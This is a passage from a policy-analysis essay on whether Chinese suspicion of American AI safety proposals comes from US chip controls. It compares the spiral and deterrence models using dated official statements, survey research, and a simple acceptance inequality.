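If American pressure causes the suspicion, complaints should become sharper after new controls and milder during a truce. The dates allow a rough check.

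| Statement | American pressure at the time | Complaint about Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October 2023 | Chip controls tightened the day before | Strong: "unilateral coercive measures" |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 26 July 2025 | Tariff truce, and H20 licences promised 12 days earlier | Very mild: "technology barriers" |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, 17 July 2026 | Curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, later partly lifted | Moderate: "overstretching" national security |
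| Yuyuan Tantian, 30 August 2026 | Distillation charges and threatened sanctions | Strong: safety talks as possible containment |
| Yuyuan Tantian, 1 October 2026 | Summit agreement a week earlier | Mild: objects to rules written without China |
| Qiushi essay, 16 November 2026 | Published hours before the data-centre rule | Strong: export controls destroy trust |
| Qiushi website extract, 27 November 2026 | Eleven days after the data-centre rule | None in the extract |

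The first five rows fit the spiral model fairly well. The best comparison is between the two Yuyuan Tantian articles, because the same account published both within five weeks. Washington didn't loosen its chip controls in between, so the summit seems to have changed the tone. But the deterrence model can also explain the change, because a negotiator who wanted concessions would talk tough before a meeting and warmly after reaching an agreement.

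Officials wrote the action plan for a conference at which they wanted foreign support, so they had reason to leave out quarrels whatever Washington was doing. The 2023 initiative can't have been a response to the previous day's controls, since Xi's staff would have drafted it earlier, but it may reflect those of October 2022.

The last two rows don't fit the pattern. Qiushi published its sharp complaint on the morning of 16 November in Beijing (the evening of the 15th in Washington), before the Commerce Department issued the data-centre rule. After the rule came out and the ministries protested, the journal's website ran an extract, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), which kept the warning about human survival but left out the passage on export controls. An editor may have just taken the first part of a long essay. Even so, the journal did not respond to the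 new control by playing down the danger of AI or presenting that danger as an American invention.

Chinese warnings about AI have grown stronger while American controls have tightened. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". By November 2026 a party journal was writing about human survival. American pressure hasn't stopped Chinese officials from taking the risk seriously, but it probably isn't why they do. Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in are more direct explanations for the change of tone.

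Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggested another cause in the DigiChina forum. She wrote that Beijing's decision makers treated the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. They began to talk about it more as Chinese models approached the frontier, partly because a country that wants to lead has to address other countries' worries. She leaves open whether the change is opportunistic. If she is right, this complicates McGuire's case for making China fall further behind so that it will take limits seriously, because a China two years behind might fear American AI more but think less about the dangers of its own.

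### The proposal that Beijing rejected

Beijing is suspicious of some AI safety proposals but accepts others. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other American AI leaders called for slowing the development of the most advanced models, and Amodei proposed a coordinated approach. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that China's Foreign Ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Beijing agreed to the AI incident channel the same month.

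Chinese readers had good grounds to connect Amodei's proposal with American power. In June he had published an essay that called for mandatory safety tests together with tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies to lead in AI. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui analysed the essay and argued that compulsory testing would add little to Anthropic's work, because it already runs such tests, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also noted that Amodei wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only for "domestic use", which left the United States free to use them against other countries.

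Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't show that the dangers are invented, and Yao and Guo themselves say that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other. They also report that the day after the essay appeared, Washington ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its strongest models, and the company had to switch them off for all its customers. This complicates their case, because an American government that used safety only to help American companies would hardly have given such an order. But the order also fed Chinese fears of being denied the best models.

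Trump also rejected the calls for restraint, arguing that limits on AI would only benefit China. So officials in each capital thought the other country would gain from the same proposal. They can't both be right about who would gain more, and their certainty suggests that each government is quick to see a hostile purpose in an idea it already dislikes.

McGuire cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" between great powers, which suggests a similar way of thinking. None of the civilian statements above describes AI talks in those terms. But civilian officials can agree to an incident channel that requires little of the armed forces, whereas inspections of data centres would probably need military consent. The strategists' views are therefore likely to matter more for the most demanding agreements than for those Beijing has accepted so far.

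### What ordinary Chinese people add

Unlike speeches, surveys can test the psychology behind the spiral model, because researchers can vary what people read and compare their answers. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, published in World Politics in 2024. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both publics, with people tending to miss how defensive moves by their own side would look to the other. They also found that imagining the rival's point of view, the usual advice, helped less than scholars had assumed and could backfire when people saw the other country's aims as a threat.

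That second finding is a warning for supporters of reassurance, because understanding the other side does not always make it less alarming. A Chinese official who thinks hard about Washington's position may discover McGuire's plan to widen the American lead, or Bessent's wish to build American values into the rules.

These results provide little direct evidence about the Chinese leadership. Leaders see intelligence reports, deal with Americans in person, and rose through a party that selects for particular views. Ordinary respondents know less and have less at stake. Chinese respondents may also repeat the official line, out of caution or because state media shaped their opinions. If a survey found that Chinese citizens resented chip controls, that resentment might reflect the leadership's messaging rather than constrain its policy.

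Public opinion could still limit what Xi can publicly accept. Yang Jiechi's anger at Anchorage was partly for viewers at home, and a concession that looked like submission would be hard to defend to them. But the Chinese public is no obvious source of pressure for an AI risk agreement, because people in China are more likely to worry about being left behind than about AI taking over. Xue told People's Daily that China is among the countries with the most positive attitudes towards AI, and agreed with his interviewer that the fear of missing a technological revolution is part of the country's collective memory.

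### How each model explains concern and suspicion together

The deterrence model holds that Beijing shares some of the fear of AI and uses that fear to bargain. On this account, Chinese officials know that Americans want cooperation on safety, so they present chip controls as the obstacle and hope Washington will remove them. Yuyuan Tantian set conditions in August that Beijing did not visibly enforce in September, and Chinese complaints were mild whenever an agreement was close. Both facts fit this account. A supporter of strength would conclude that Washington should ignore the complaints and wait, since Beijing's own fear will lead it to negotiate.

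In the spiral model, the fear and the suspicion are both real and work against each other. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues, much as Jervis might have, that the harder each side seeks security through a technological advantage, the more insecurity both may create. She wants cooperation on cyber attacks and loss of control, but warns that AI security must not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange. The spiral model better explains why such arguments appear in writing for Chinese officials and why distrust has led Beijing to give up useful chips.

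The acceptance inequality shows how a government could hold both views and still behave consistently. As with the nuclear pledge, no penalty depends on the answer, so Beijing accepts if

q ≥ h / (b + h)

In the earlier invented example, a new chip control left Beijing's belief in American sincerity (q) at 0.31. An incident channel with a benefit (b) of 1 and a possible harm (h) of 0.2 requires a q of only 0.17, so Beijing accepts it. A slowdown with a benefit of 4 and a possible harm of 3 requires a q of 0.43, so Beijing refuses. If fear of AI doubled the slowdown's benefit to 8, the required q would fall to 0.27, and Beijing would accept even though its trust in Washington had not increased.

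This is close to what Beijing did in September, when it accepted the channel and dismissed the slowdown. A calculating rival would have made the same two choices, so this doesn't settle which model is right. But it does mean that Americans need not take Chinese suspicion as proof that the concern is fake. They also shouldn't expect the concern to overcome the suspicion when the proposal is a cap on what China may build.
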